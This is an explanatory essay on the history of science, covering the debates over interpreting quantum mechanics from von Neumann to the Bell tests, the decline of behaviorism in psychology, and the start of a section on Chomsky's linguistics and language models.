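Unlike psychoanalysts, physicists could readily check each other's results. Quantum mechanics, which Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others worked out in 1925 and 1926, predicts measurements of atoms and light very accurately. But for about forty years, nobody knew how to test any account of what particles are like between measurements. Most physicists accepted, or at least didn't question, the account from Niels Bohr's circle in Copenhagen.

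### The measurement problem

Quantum mechanics describes a particle with a wave function, a mathematical expression physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. Between measurements, the wave function changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. The particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as "here" and "there".

Nobody observes such a combination. A detector finds the particle in one place, and physicists replace the wave function with a new one for that place, a step they call collapse. Schrödinger's equation contains no such step. Detectors are made of atoms, so the equation should apply to them too, and it predicts that the detector will also end up in a superposition. The measurement problem is to explain why people nevertheless see a single result.

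Bohr thought that experimenters have to describe their apparatus in terms of classical physics, because otherwise they could not tell each other what they had done. "Wave" and "particle" are both classical ideas, and he held that each applies only in certain experiments, a view he called complementarity. He and Heisenberg also thought that an unobserved particle has no definite position. Albert Einstein disagreed. If he was right, there might be hidden variables, unknown facts about each particle that determine the result of a measurement in advance.

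### Von Neumann's proof and Hermann's objection

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables. He assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if no experiment can measure both at once.

An electron's spin shows how the proof works. In suitable units, measuring spin along any direction always gives +1 or −1, but nobody can measure it along two perpendicular directions, *x* and *y*, at the same time. Quantum mechanics treats the sum of the *x* and *y* spins as a separate quantity, which experimenters measure along the diagonal. The result is always +1.41 or −1.41 (the square root of 2).

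Suppose a physicist prepares many electrons with spin +1 along *x*. Their spin along *y* averages 0, so the sum of the two should average 1. It does, because the diagonal measurement gives +1.41 about 85 percent of the time and −1.41 about 15 percent of the time.

Suppose that hidden variables fix all three values for each electron. Electrons with the same hidden variables all give the same results, so the average of each quantity is its value. If averages add within such a group, 1.41 or −1.41 must be the sum of two numbers that are each 1 or −1. But such a sum can only be −2, 0 or 2. Von Neumann concluded that no such groups exist.

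The German philosopher Grete Hermann found the gap in von Neumann's proof against hidden variables in 1935. For electrons physicists know how to prepare, the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages. This need not hold within each group of electrons that shares the same hidden variables, because the groups only have to give the right averages when mixed together. In *Homer nodded*, Mermin and Schack (2018) agree with Hermann and point out that a theory can drop this assumption for the groups and leave ordinary quantum mechanics intact.

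Others defend von Neumann. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, builds on work by Jeffrey Bub and argues that von Neumann defined the sum of two such quantities as whatever has the right average. On this reading, the additivity rule is true by definition and cannot be the mistake. Von Neumann then proved the narrower but correct result that a theory with hidden variables cannot represent physical quantities in the way quantum mechanics does, by mathematical objects called operators. In such a theory, some measurements will not reveal a value the particle already had.

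Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum, through the operators, so the additivity rule is a claim that can be false. The two sides accept the same mathematics but disagree about which assumption is at fault. Von Neumann wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say causality was finished, which supports Dieks. But he also wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical account to be possible, and it is understandable that readers took this as ruling one out.

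Dieks shows that leading Copenhagen physicists engaged with Hermann's work, so the usual story that physicists ignored her because the Copenhagen view was so dominant is too simple. She sent an early version of her paper to several leading physicists, and Bohr, Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker discussed how to answer it. Von Weizsäcker conceded that the mathematics alone could not exclude hidden variables, but after months of discussion Heisenberg persuaded Hermann that physics didn't need them anyway. She published her criticism of von Neumann's proof in an obscure philosophical series and left him out of the summary she wrote for a well-known science journal. The Copenhagen physicists hardly mentioned her work in print, so other people went on citing the proof.

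### Bohm's counterexample

In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published the kind of theory that von Neumann had supposedly ruled out. His theory revived Louis de Broglie's 1927 idea that every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. It gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, but Bohm had no version consistent with relativity.

Bohm's theory escapes von Neumann's proof because measuring a particle's momentum doesn't reveal the momentum it already had. For example, a particle in a closed box can be at rest, yet an experimenter who opens the box and measures the particle's momentum will find it moving. Einstein, Wolfgang Pauli and Heisenberg all disliked this feature. Von Neumann seems to have been less troubled, since Bohm heard that von Neumann thought the work correct and even elegant.

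Bohm published the theory from exile. He had refused to tell a congressional committee about his links with the Communist Party, and although a court acquitted him, Princeton did not renew his appointment. He moved to São Paulo in 1951, and American officials confiscated his passport. Some historians think his political troubles are why physicists rejected his theory. The historian Olival Freire argues in *Science and exile* that they mattered less than the way physicists regarded the subject. Brazil's research agency knowingly paid for work on Bohm's theory, and his main critics were in Europe, beyond the reach of American anticommunism.

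Léon Rosenfeld, Bohr's former assistant, was the most determined defender of the Copenhagen interpretation. He told Bohm that there was "not the slightest controversial point" about complementarity. He also wrote to the editors of *Nature* suggesting that they not publish one of Bohm's papers, and they dropped it. Later he advised a publisher against translating one of de Broglie's books. Pauli called Bohm's theory "artificial metaphysics". Freire thinks such labels did lasting harm, because a young physicist could not build a career on a question that everyone called philosophical.

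Other critics had a better argument, which was that the theory made no new predictions. At a meeting in Brazil, the American physicist Isidor Rabi told Bohm that he wanted to see it predict something before quantum mechanics did. Bohm answered that people had once said the same about atoms. That was a fair reply in 1952, but he and his collaborators spent the decade looking for a new prediction and never found one. One of them, Mario Bunge, gave up on the theory in the 1960s for this reason.

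### Everett's thesis

Hugh Everett, a student of John Wheeler's at Princeton, proposed that the wave function never collapses. If a detector measures a particle in a superposition, the detector enters a superposition too, and so does anyone who reads it. Each result occurs in its own branch, and the observer in that branch sees only that result. Physicists later named this the "many worlds" interpretation. It removes Bohr's division between a quantum system and a classical apparatus, but it adds a great many unobservable branches.

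Wheeler admired both Everett and Bohr, and in 1956 he took a draft of Everett's thesis to Copenhagen to get Bohr's approval. One of Bohr's colleagues described it as theology. Princeton accepted the thesis in 1957, and Everett published a shortened version. Wheeler had wanted him to remove his criticisms of other interpretations from it. Everett, who was already working for the Pentagon, visited Copenhagen in 1959 and convinced nobody. *How can it be like that?* (2023) quotes a later letter about the "hopelessly wrong ideas" Everett had come to sell. Everett never published on the subject again, and his paper received no more than 20 citations in its first ten years.

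Unlike Bohm, Everett had no political troubles, yet his theory did just as badly. *Making Sense of the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2018), whose author prefers Bohr's view, argues that Everett did get a fair hearing. It cites a 1962 conference at Xavier University in Cincinnati where prominent physicists discussed his ideas and proposed flying him in to explain them. But Everett had already left the field by then.

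### Bell's inequality

John Bell, a physicist from Belfast who designed particle accelerators for a living, read Bohm's papers in 1952 and concluded that von Neumann must have made a mistake. He couldn't read von Neumann's book, which was available only in German. The following year he offered to give his future doctoral supervisor a talk on either the foundations of quantum theory or accelerators, and the supervisor chose accelerators. Bell returned to the question about ten years later, while on leave in the United States.

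Bell wrote two papers there. The first, which came out only in 1966, repeated Hermann's objection, which he did not know about. The second, dated 1964, started from an odd feature of Bohm's theory: a measurement on one particle can instantly affect another far away. Bell asked whether a better theory of hidden variables could be local, meaning free of such effects, and proved that it could not be if the predictions of quantum mechanics are correct.

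Experimenters usually use the four-setting version that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969. A source sends the two photons of each pair in opposite directions, each to a polarizing filter. The experimenter on the left sets the filter to one of two angles, *a* or *a′*, and the one on the right chooses between *b* and *b′*. Each records +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it does not.

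If local hidden variables exist, every pair of photons carries four numbers, *A*, *A′*, *B* and *B′*, which are the results it would give at each angle. Each number is +1 or −1, and because of locality the numbers on the left do not depend on the angle chosen on the right. For each pair, consider the quantity:

*S* = *AB* + *AB′* + *A′B* − *A′B′* = *A*(*B* + *B′*) + *A′*(*B* − *B′*)

If *B* and *B′* are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. So *S* is always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot be more than 2. The experimenters can measure only one of the four products on any pair, so they average each product over different pairs. This is valid as long as their choice of angles is independent of the hidden variables.

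For suitably entangled photons, whose shared wave function does not split into a separate one for each photon, quantum mechanics instead predicts an average product of cos 2*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the two filters. Suppose *a* = 0°, *a′* = 45°, *b* = 22.5° and *b′* = −22.5°.

| Settings | Angle between filters | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 22.5° | 0.707 |
| *a*, *b′* | 22.5° | 0.707 |
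| *a′*, *b* | 22.5° | 0.707 |
| *a′*, *b′* | 67.5° | −0.707 |

The first three products add up to 2.12, and subtracting −0.707 gives about 2.83. An experiment could therefore test quantum mechanics against every local hidden-variable theory at once. Bohm's theory is not local, so it also predicts 2.83, and no test of this kind can refute it.

### The tests

Clauser wanted to do the experiment as a young postdoc. According to *The Laureates of the Nobel Prize in Physics 2022. Some personal memories* (2023), Richard Feynman threw him out of his office and told him to come back when he had found an error in the theory's predictions. Charles Townes at Berkeley was more curious, and hired him to spend half his time on the experiment and half on radio astronomy.

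Clauser and Stuart Freedman, a graduate student, published the first test in 1972. They used pairs of photons from calcium atoms. As quantum mechanics predicted, their result violated a version of Bell's limit, by about six standard deviations. Holt's experiment at Harvard gave the opposite result. By 1976, two further experiments, one by Clauser and one by Edward Fry, had resolved the conflict in favor of quantum mechanics. In 1982 Alain Aspect in France reported a test in which the settings changed while the photons were in flight, so that a signal traveling at the speed of light could not carry the setting on one side to the other in time.

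A skeptic could still object that the detectors missed most of the photons, and that the ones they caught might be unrepresentative. In 2015 three groups each ran an experiment that addressed both concerns. The first, in Delft, the Netherlands, measured electrons in diamonds 1.3 kilometers apart and got *S* = 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20, from 245 trials. This was modest evidence on its own, but groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, soon got much stronger statistics with photons. Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work with entangled photons.

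### Suppression or indifference?

Clauser never got the academic career that his experiment might have earned him. When Aspect described his plans to Bell in the 1970s, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position. Aspect did, and Bell encouraged him but warned that most physicists thought the subject was for crackpots. Freire (2006), in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, describes physicists like Clauser and Bell as quantum dissenters, who agreed on little except that the foundations of quantum mechanics were worth studying.

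Critics of the Copenhagen interpretation also had trouble publishing. In the early 1970s Samuel Goudsmit, who edited *Physical Review*, told referees to reject papers on the interpretation of quantum mechanics unless they made new quantitative predictions. Some of the discussion moved to *Epistemological Letters*, an informal Swiss newsletter. A privately funded group in California also kept Bell's theorem under discussion.

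Most physicists, however, had no Copenhagen doctrine to enforce. Of 43 textbooks on quantum mechanics published between 1928 and 1937, 40 covered Heisenberg's uncertainty principle but only eight mentioned complementarity. After the war, American departments had to train far more students and concentrated on calculation. Freire concludes that a few physicists around Bohr defended the interpretation, while the rest applied the theory and assumed that the founders had dealt with the problem of interpreting it.

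The historian Don Howard argues in *Who invented the "copenhagen interpretation"?* (2004) that the supposed Copenhagen doctrine was an invention of the mid-1950s, mainly Heisenberg's, and that critics such as Bohm and the philosopher Karl Popper then helped to spread it. Bohr did not use wave function collapse in his account of measurement, and he gave the observer's mind no special role.

When Rosenfeld objected to the name "Copenhagen interpretation", Heisenberg admitted that it was unfortunate because it might suggest that there were other interpretations, which he called nonsense. Howard is probably right that there was no single doctrine, but Heisenberg's letters show that Bohr's allies agreed that the question was closed, even if they didn't agree on the answer.

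Indifference also made suppression easier. Rosenfeld could stop a paper with one letter because few other physicists cared enough to object. Until the 1960s they had a respectable reason not to care, since no experiment could tell the interpretations apart. Bell's theorem partly removed that reason by leading to the sort of quantitative test that Goudsmit's rule required, but people who worked on it still risked their careers for another decade or more. That risk is the best evidence that prejudice played a part. Von Neumann's proof probably mattered less than is usually thought, because Pauli, Rosenfeld and Heisenberg did not rely on it against Bohm.

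The Copenhagen view began to lose its dominance before the experiments. In the 1960s Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate who was hard to dismiss as a crank, argued publicly with Rosenfeld about measurement, and physicists began to see that the orthodox camp was divided. Lasers then made the experiments more accurate. From the 1990s, quantum cryptography and computing gave entanglement practical uses, and the foundations of quantum theory became a respectable subject.

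### What physicists think now

In 2025 *Nature* asked researchers which interpretation of quantum mechanics they preferred. It emailed more than 15,000 who had recently published work involving the theory, and also invited people at a conference for its centenary. More than 1,100 replied. *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, *Scientific American*'s reprint of *Nature*'s article, reports their answers.

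| Interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic (the wave function describes only knowledge or information) | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
| Bohm's theory | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse (wave functions sometimes collapse without a measurement) | 4% |
| Relational (quantum states describe only relations between systems) | 4% |

Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favorite interpretation was correct, while the others called it adequate or merely useful. Among those who chose Copenhagen, 29 percent said the wave function is real and 63 percent said it is only information about results, so the label still covers more than one view, as Howard would expect. Nearly half of the experimenters chose Copenhagen, compared with 20 percent of people who had done research on quantum foundations or philosophy. Specialists may have seen its weaknesses, or people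 who already disliked it may have been more likely to become specialists. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, and physicists who care about the question were probably more likely to do so.

The dissenters gained recognition for their subject, but their view of reality did not prevail. Bohm, Everett and Bell all hoped to describe a world that exists whether or not anyone measures it. But *“Philosophysics” at the University of Vienna* (2021) points out that the field they revived largely merged with quantum information science, in which Zeilinger's influential Vienna school holds a "Neo-Copenhagen" view and treats the wave function as information.

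The Copenhagen interpretation also does not depend on an older generation that learned it from the founders. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks down the *Nature* survey by career stage and finds a wide range of views in every generation, though Copenhagen is still the most common overall. Bohr died in 1962 and Heisenberg in 1976, so today's younger physicists had no founder to fear. Many of them probably prefer it because they learned it and it is enough for their calculations.

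## What displaced behaviorism in psychology

Most American psychologists lost interest in behaviorism, the view that psychology should study what people and animals do rather than what goes on in their minds, during B. F. Skinner's lifetime. Skinner was its best-known advocate and kept writing until he died in 1990, so its decline did not depend on his death. Some of the experiments against behaviorism were excellent, but they came either too early or too late to explain the decline, contrary to the usual account that experiments refuted behaviorism and a "cognitive revolution" replaced it.

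### Watson's program

In the early twentieth century, most psychologists defined their subject as the study of consciousness. Their main method was introspection, in which trained observers reported their own sensations and feelings. John B. Watson, who studied animals at Johns Hopkins University, complained that introspection gave psychologists no way to settle disagreements. If two laboratories got different results, each could say that the other's observers were badly trained, whereas a chemist would look for impure chemicals. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) proposed that psychologists stop referring to consciousness and try to predict and control behavior.

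Watson used color vision to show how psychologists could study perception without asking what the subject experiences. An experimenter feeds an animal when it goes to one of two colored lights and punishes it when it goes to the other. Once the animal has learned which light to choose, the experimenter changes the brightness of the lights. If the animal still chooses correctly, it must be responding to wavelength. The same test works on a person who insists that two reds look identical. Watson also wanted to measure how quickly people learn, what mistakes they make and how long a habit lasts.

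He had less to offer on imagination, judgment and reasoning. He wrote that psychologists had no behavioral methods for studying these yet and might as well set the topics aside for a time. He suspected that thinking consists of tiny movements of the speech muscles, but admitted that it might never be possible to examine them.

Watson acknowledged that, after nearly twelve years of experiments on animals, it was natural for him to drift into a theory that suited that work. Behaviorists' later reliance on rats may therefore be partly a founder effect, though rats are also cheap and easy to control.

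Watson did not stay to lead the school. Johns Hopkins made him resign in 1920 over an affair with a graduate student, Rosalie Rayner, and he went into advertising. He kept writing popular books on psychology, but he no longer had a laboratory or students. *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* (Braat, Engelen et al., 2020) reports that his 1913 paper had attracted little attention until about the time he left Johns Hopkins. He had also put into words a change already under way. *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* (Leahey, 1992) reports that nobody at the American Psychological Association's 1910 meeting defended the old definition of psychology as the study of consciousness.

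### Several schools under one name

Rival versions of behaviorism multiplied after Watson left, as Young and Weimer would expect when a founder departs early. The most influential came from Clark Hull at Yale, Edward Tolman at Berkeley and Skinner, who spent most of his career at Harvard. All three studied how animals learn, but they disagreed about what a theory of learning should contain.

Suppose a rat finds food on the left side of a maze and afterwards turns left more often. Hull would say the food reduced the rat's hunger and so strengthened a habit of turning left. He wrote equations for the strength of such habits and thought the habits stood for unknown processes in the nervous system. Tolman would say the rat now expects food on the left. He considered such expectations real, although scientists can only infer them from behavior. Skinner would record that food followed left turns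 and that left turns became more frequent. He thought adding a habit or an expectation to this record explained nothing further.

Skinner's main tool was a box in which a rat gets a food pellet by pressing a bar. He called an event a reinforcer if it makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. He measured how often the rat pressed and found that this depended heavily on the schedule of rewards. A rat that gets food after an unpredictable number of presses will press fast and continue long after the food stops. Skinner accepted that people have toothaches and private thoughts, but he wanted to explain these by the same principles as bar-pressing.

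Behaviorists agreed on little except their standard of evidence, which did much to hold the school together. A psychologist who wrote about images or intentions had to explain how anyone else could check the claims. In the 1930s many philosophers and scientists also held that a scientific term must be defined in terms of measurement, which made behaviorism look like the most scientific option. Businesses, schools and hospitals had some use for its results too.

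Even so, behaviorists shared psychology with other large groups. Braat and colleagues collected 119,278 papers published in psychology journals between 1920 and 1970, and used software to group authors who were often cited together. In the 1920s, the group that included Watson made up 19 percent of the most-cited authors. Mental testers and educational psychologists made up 32 percent, and a group of introspectionists and Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive whole patterns, made up 25 percent. Citations don't show whether the citing author agreed. Behaviorists probably had more influence later, since Hull was still working on aptitude tests in the 1920s.

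### Results that behaviorists did not expect

Tolman and his student Charles Honzik produced one of the earliest anomalies in 1930. They had three groups of hungry rats run a maze once a day. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day on. The first group made steadily fewer mistakes, while the others at first improved only a little. Once the third group had found food, its mistakes fell almost immediately to the first group's level. If food were necessary for learning, the third group should have improved gradually, as the first had. Those rats must have learned the maze earlier without showing it, which Tolman called latent learning. He concluded that reward affects performance rather than learning (Ormrod, 2008).

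Hull dealt with such results by revising his theory so that reward size affected how hard an animal works, and no longer how much it learns. In Lakatos's terms, he changed the protective belt and kept the core. Tolman also stayed in the school. Many psychologists think he gave up behaviorism in his 1948 paper on "cognitive maps", the mental layouts of a maze that he thought rats form. Delmore's *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* argues that they are reading later psychology into it. Latent learning was thus a problem that one behaviorist raised for another, a quarter of a century before the supposed revolution.

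Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner's, ran a business that trained animals for shows and advertisements. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes animals that learned a trick and then gradually stopped doing it properly. Its title is a play on that of Skinner's first book. The Brelands rewarded a raccoon with food for putting coins in a metal box. It managed one coin with some trouble, but when it had two, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after some weeks they began dropping the coins, pushing them with their snouts and tossing them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and did not earn enough food for the day. Making the animals hungrier made the problem worse.

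The raccoon was treating the coins as it would a crayfish, and the pigs were rooting for food. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". They blamed three unstated assumptions of behaviorists: that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that an animal can learn to connect any response with any stimulus about equally well.

These were anecdotes from a business, without control groups, but they are persuasive because the same failures happened in one animal after another and the Brelands lost work because of them. Biologists and anthropologists welcomed the paper. In an interview in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian recalled that behavior analysts, including Skinner at first, thought the couple had abandoned them. The Brelands had not, and they kept using conditioning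 to train animals.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested the third assumption properly in 1966. They gave thirsty rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at every lick. They then made some of the rats ill, with X-rays or a drug, and gave others an electric shock. Later they offered the rats sweet water without the flash and click, and plain water with both.

| Cue | After illness | After shock |
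|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Rats avoided it | Rats drank |
| Flash and click | Rats drank | Rats avoided it |

The rats must have connected taste more readily with illness, and lights and sounds more readily with pain. If the taste had simply been easier to notice, they would have avoided it after either harm, and if illness had simply been the worse punishment, they would have avoided both cues after it, but they did neither. Myers, a textbook author, contrasts this with the learning researcher Gregory Kimble's claim, made ten years earlier, that almost any activity an organism is capable of can be conditioned to any stimulus it can perceive.

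Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought it used too many treatments and others too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or flavor, and got the same pattern. The reviewers had some grounds for caution. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a retrospective, calls the experiment a landmark but says it lacked important controls. For example, illness alone might make a rat wary of any strong taste. Later experiments addressed such possibilities, and the effect held up.

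Garcia and the Brelands showed that some associations are easier to learn than others, so psychologists could no longer say that all are equally easy. But they showed this with Watson's method, by conditioning animals and watching what they did. Their results also came after many psychologists had turned to studying memory, attention and problem-solving in people.

### Chomsky's review and a late reply

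Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) applied his account of bar-pressing to speech. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Chomsky, then a young linguist at MIT, argued that Skinner's terms had clear meanings in the laboratory but lost them outside it. In his view, Skinner's account covers almost nothing people say if readers take it literally, and if they take it loosely, it is no more scientific than the traditional vocabulary and usually less clear.

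Skinner said that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or mentioned last summer's camping trip. Skinner could find a property to match each remark, but only after hearing it, so he could not have predicted any of them. Skinner also thought that a person or thing controls the use of its name, but Chomsky had often said "Moscow" without ever having been there.

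Skinner recalled, in a remark reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's edition of *Verbal Behavior*, that he read half a dozen pages of Chomsky's review, decided that it missed the point, and stopped. The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale replied in 1970. He said Chomsky had not disproved Skinner's hypothesis that the known principles of learning are enough to explain speech. He denied that Skinner had merely renamed reference and meaning, since an experimenter can change the supposed causes of a remark and see what happens. He added that complicated speech might come from simple processes acting together. He also complained that Chomsky had attacked ideas Skinner did not hold, such as Hull's theory that rewards work by reducing a drive like hunger.

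MacCorquodale was right about that, and Chomsky wrote in his 1967 preface that he had meant to criticize a whole tradition through its most careful representative. An experimenter could also show people different paintings to find out which features make them say "Dutch", instead of inventing a cause after they respond. But in thirteen years, behaviorists had done very few such experiments on ordinary speech. Skinner later admitted that he had probably shirked a responsibility by not answering Chomsky, as the B. F. Skinner Foundation also records.

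Chomsky came to write the review less directly than the usual story suggests. Radick shows in *The Unmaking of a Modern Synthesis* that Chomsky still accepted behaviorism in the mid-1950s, when he had already worked out much of his theory of grammar. He turned against behaviorism between the summer of 1956 and the autumn of 1958, as he came to see it as support for a rival approach to grammar. The main advocate of that approach was the linguist Charles Hockett, and Radick thinks the review was aimed at Hockett at least as much as at Skinner. Chomsky's arguments began in a dispute among linguists and were not prompted by any psychological experiment, though this does not weaken them.

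### The computer as a respectable model of the mind

Behaviorists distrusted talk of inner processes because nobody could define or check them. Computers weakened this objection because they store information, follow rules and can work toward a goal, and an engineer can trace every step. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, had already made it respectable to describe a machine as having a purpose. At a symposium at MIT in September 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program that proved theorems in logic. A psychologist could now write a theory of problem-solving as a program, and if the theory left out a step, the program would not work.

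Psychologists also learned to measure mental steps. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of up to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. Each additional digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people compare the digit with every item in memory, one after another, much as a simple program searches a list. Other psychologists disputed this because searching all the items at once could produce similar times. But both sides based their arguments on how quickly people pressed a lever, which Watson would have accepted as evidence.

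Leahey makes a strong case that the main pressure for change came from outside psychology. Newell and Simon first published in computer science and economics, and Chomsky was a linguist. Psychologists had no influential textbook of their own until Ulric Neisser published *Cognitive Psychology* in 1967. When the psychologist Bernard Baars interviewed people on both sides, almost all of them praised good cognitive experiments, but none described a result that behaviorists had been unable to explain. Leahey infers that psychologists who already believed in the cognitive approach designed these experiments to persuade others.

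British psychologists also took up the information-processing approach, even though Britain had hardly any behaviorism to replace. When George Miller, a founder of cognitive psychology, attacked behaviorism in a talk at Oxford in 1963, he puzzled his audience. He later found out that England had only three behaviorists and that none of them had been in the room. The computer can explain why the approach spread in Britain, but the failures of behaviorism cannot.

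The Second World War probably helped too, by putting psychologists to work with engineers, as did the foundations that paid for collaboration between disciplines afterwards. Hull died in 1952 and Tolman in 1959, which may have made it easier for their students to change direction.

### Was there a revolution?

Leahey thinks the cognitive revolution is largely a myth. In Kuhn's account a revolution overthrows a paradigm, but behaviorists had never agreed on the basic terms of their science, so they had no paradigm to overthrow. The change also took too long to count as a revolution, from about 1948 to at least 1971, and most of the people Baars interviewed had not thought of it as one at the time. They began to talk of a revolution after Kuhn's book came out in 1962. James Jenkins, who ran a research center at the University of Minnesota, remembered that everybody carried a copy.

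Citation counts give some support to both sides. In *Changes in Modern Psychology*, Friman and colleagues (1993) tested whether cognitive psychology had displaced its rivals by analyzing citations to leading journals of cognitive psychology, behavioral psychology and psychoanalysis from 1979 to 1988. They found that cognitive psychology was rising, but that citation rates for behavioral psychology were also high and did not fall.

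In a 1999 study, Richard Robins, Samuel Gosling and Kenneth Craik searched four general psychology journals and dissertations for words typical of each school, and counted how often the four journals cited each school's own publications. According to American Scientist's *Psychological Science at the Crossroads*, cognitive psychology passed behavioral psychology in about 1971 by subject matter and about 1979 by citations. An apparent revival of behaviorism in 1992 came from articles in memory of Skinner.

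Friman's data begin in the year the citation lead changed hands, so they could have missed much of the decline. The studies also measured different things. Behaviorists could keep citing one another's journals while other psychologists stopped reading them, which would produce both results. Braat and colleagues point out that Robins's word searches are rough, because an article can contain "cognitive" without belonging to the cognitive school, and many behaviorist articles do not mention "reinforcement" or "conditioning". But behaviorism lost its place in general psychology, even if Leahey is right that the loss was gradual and that cognitive psychologists kept much of its method.

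### What survived

Roediger (2004), in *What Happened to Behaviorism*, doubted that behaviorism had disappeared. Radick notes that it thrived in clinics after it fell out of fashion in psychology departments. Applied behavior analysts, who follow Skinner, mostly teach autistic children. They break a task such as getting dressed into small steps, reward each step and record the child's progress. Studies of intensive early programs have reported gains in test scores and everyday skills, but many of these studies were small or did not assign children at random. Some autistic adults object that therapists trained them to hide harmless habits.

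The most influential theory to survive is a learning rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. They wanted to explain an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin had discovered in the late 1960s. Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock. Then he presented the noise and a light together, again followed by a shock. These rats later showed little fear of the light alone, whereas rats trained only on the noise and light together feared the light strongly. Both groups had experienced the light with the shock equally often, so the number of pairings alone could not explain the difference.

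Rescorla and Wagner proposed that animals learn only to the extent that an outcome surprises them:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (λ − total strength of all the cues present)

Here λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and the part in brackets is the surprise. If λ is 100 and the learning rate is 0.3 for both cues, the noise gains 0.3 × 100 = 30 on its first pairing with shock and 0.3 × 70 = 21 on its second. After ten pairings its strength is about 97.2, so the shock is hardly a surprise and the light can gain little strength.

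| | Noise alone first | Noise and light together from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise on the first joint trial | 2.8 | 100 |
| Light's gain on that trial | 0.8 | 30 |
| Light's strength after many joint trials | 1.4 | 50 |

The rule treats the fading of a response as unlearning, but Pavlov had already found that a faded response often returns after a rest. Another known fault is that it fits Garcia and Koelling's results only if each pairing of cue and harm has its own learning rate. Psychologists still use the rule because it is simple and explains a great deal besides blocking.

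In 1981 the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out that the rule is essentially the same as one that engineers had devised in 1960 to train artificial neurons. They extended it to predictions that change from moment to moment. In their version, called temporal-difference learning, the surprise is:

surprise = reward now + γ × next prediction − current prediction

The number γ is usually a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. With this rule, a backgammon program can learn from a move that makes winning look more likely, without waiting for the end of the game. The rule became a central method of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine cells in monkeys' brains follow much the same pattern. The cells fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a monkey has learned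 that a signal predicts the juice, they fire at the signal instead, and if the juice doesn't come, they fire less than usual.

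## Chomsky's linguistics and the challenge from language models

Chomsky's attack on Skinner grew out of a new theory of grammar that made him the dominant figure in American linguistics within about ten years. He held that children could not learn a language from what they hear unless they were born with some knowledge of grammar. Engineers have since built language models that learn to write fluent English from text, without built-in grammar and with almost no help from his theory. Linguists disagree about whether this refutes his claim.

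### Generative grammar and the innateness argument

Before Chomsky, the leading American linguists looked for procedures for extracting the structure of a language from samples of it. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes how Chomsky's teacher, Zellig Harris, found the boundaries between parts of words from how predictable the next sound was.

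In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky instead argued that a grammar should be a set of explicit rules that generates every sentence of a language and nothing else. For example, a sentence can be a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and a noun phrase can contain a clause, as in "the dog that chased the cat". A few such rules generate infinitely many sentences. Other rules, called transformations, rearrange a sentence, for instance to turn a statement into a question.

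Chomsky also used questions to make his best-known argument about learning, which linguists call the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A child who hears "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?" could conclude that English speakers form questions by moving the first "is" to the front. But that rule turns "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?", a mistake children don't seem to make. They move the "is" of the main clause, which requires them to group words into phrases. Chomsky thought that children rarely hear a sentence that shows which rule is correct, so they must be born considering only rules based on phrases. Critics have since found such sentences in newspapers and in speech to children, though not many.

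Chomsky called the inborn knowledge universal grammar. He believed that it was specific to language and to humans, and that it limited which languages people can learn. If so, it explains why children learn language so quickly and why the world's languages have so much in common.

This argument is right that any set of sentences fits many possible rules, so every learner needs some preference among them, which computer scientists call an inductive bias. The disagreement is over whether the human bias is specific to language.

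Chomsky also dismissed statistics, using two examples. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, while "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is both meaningless and ungrammatical. He assumed that neither had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds. This was a fair criticism of models that only counted which words had followed which others.

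### How the school held together

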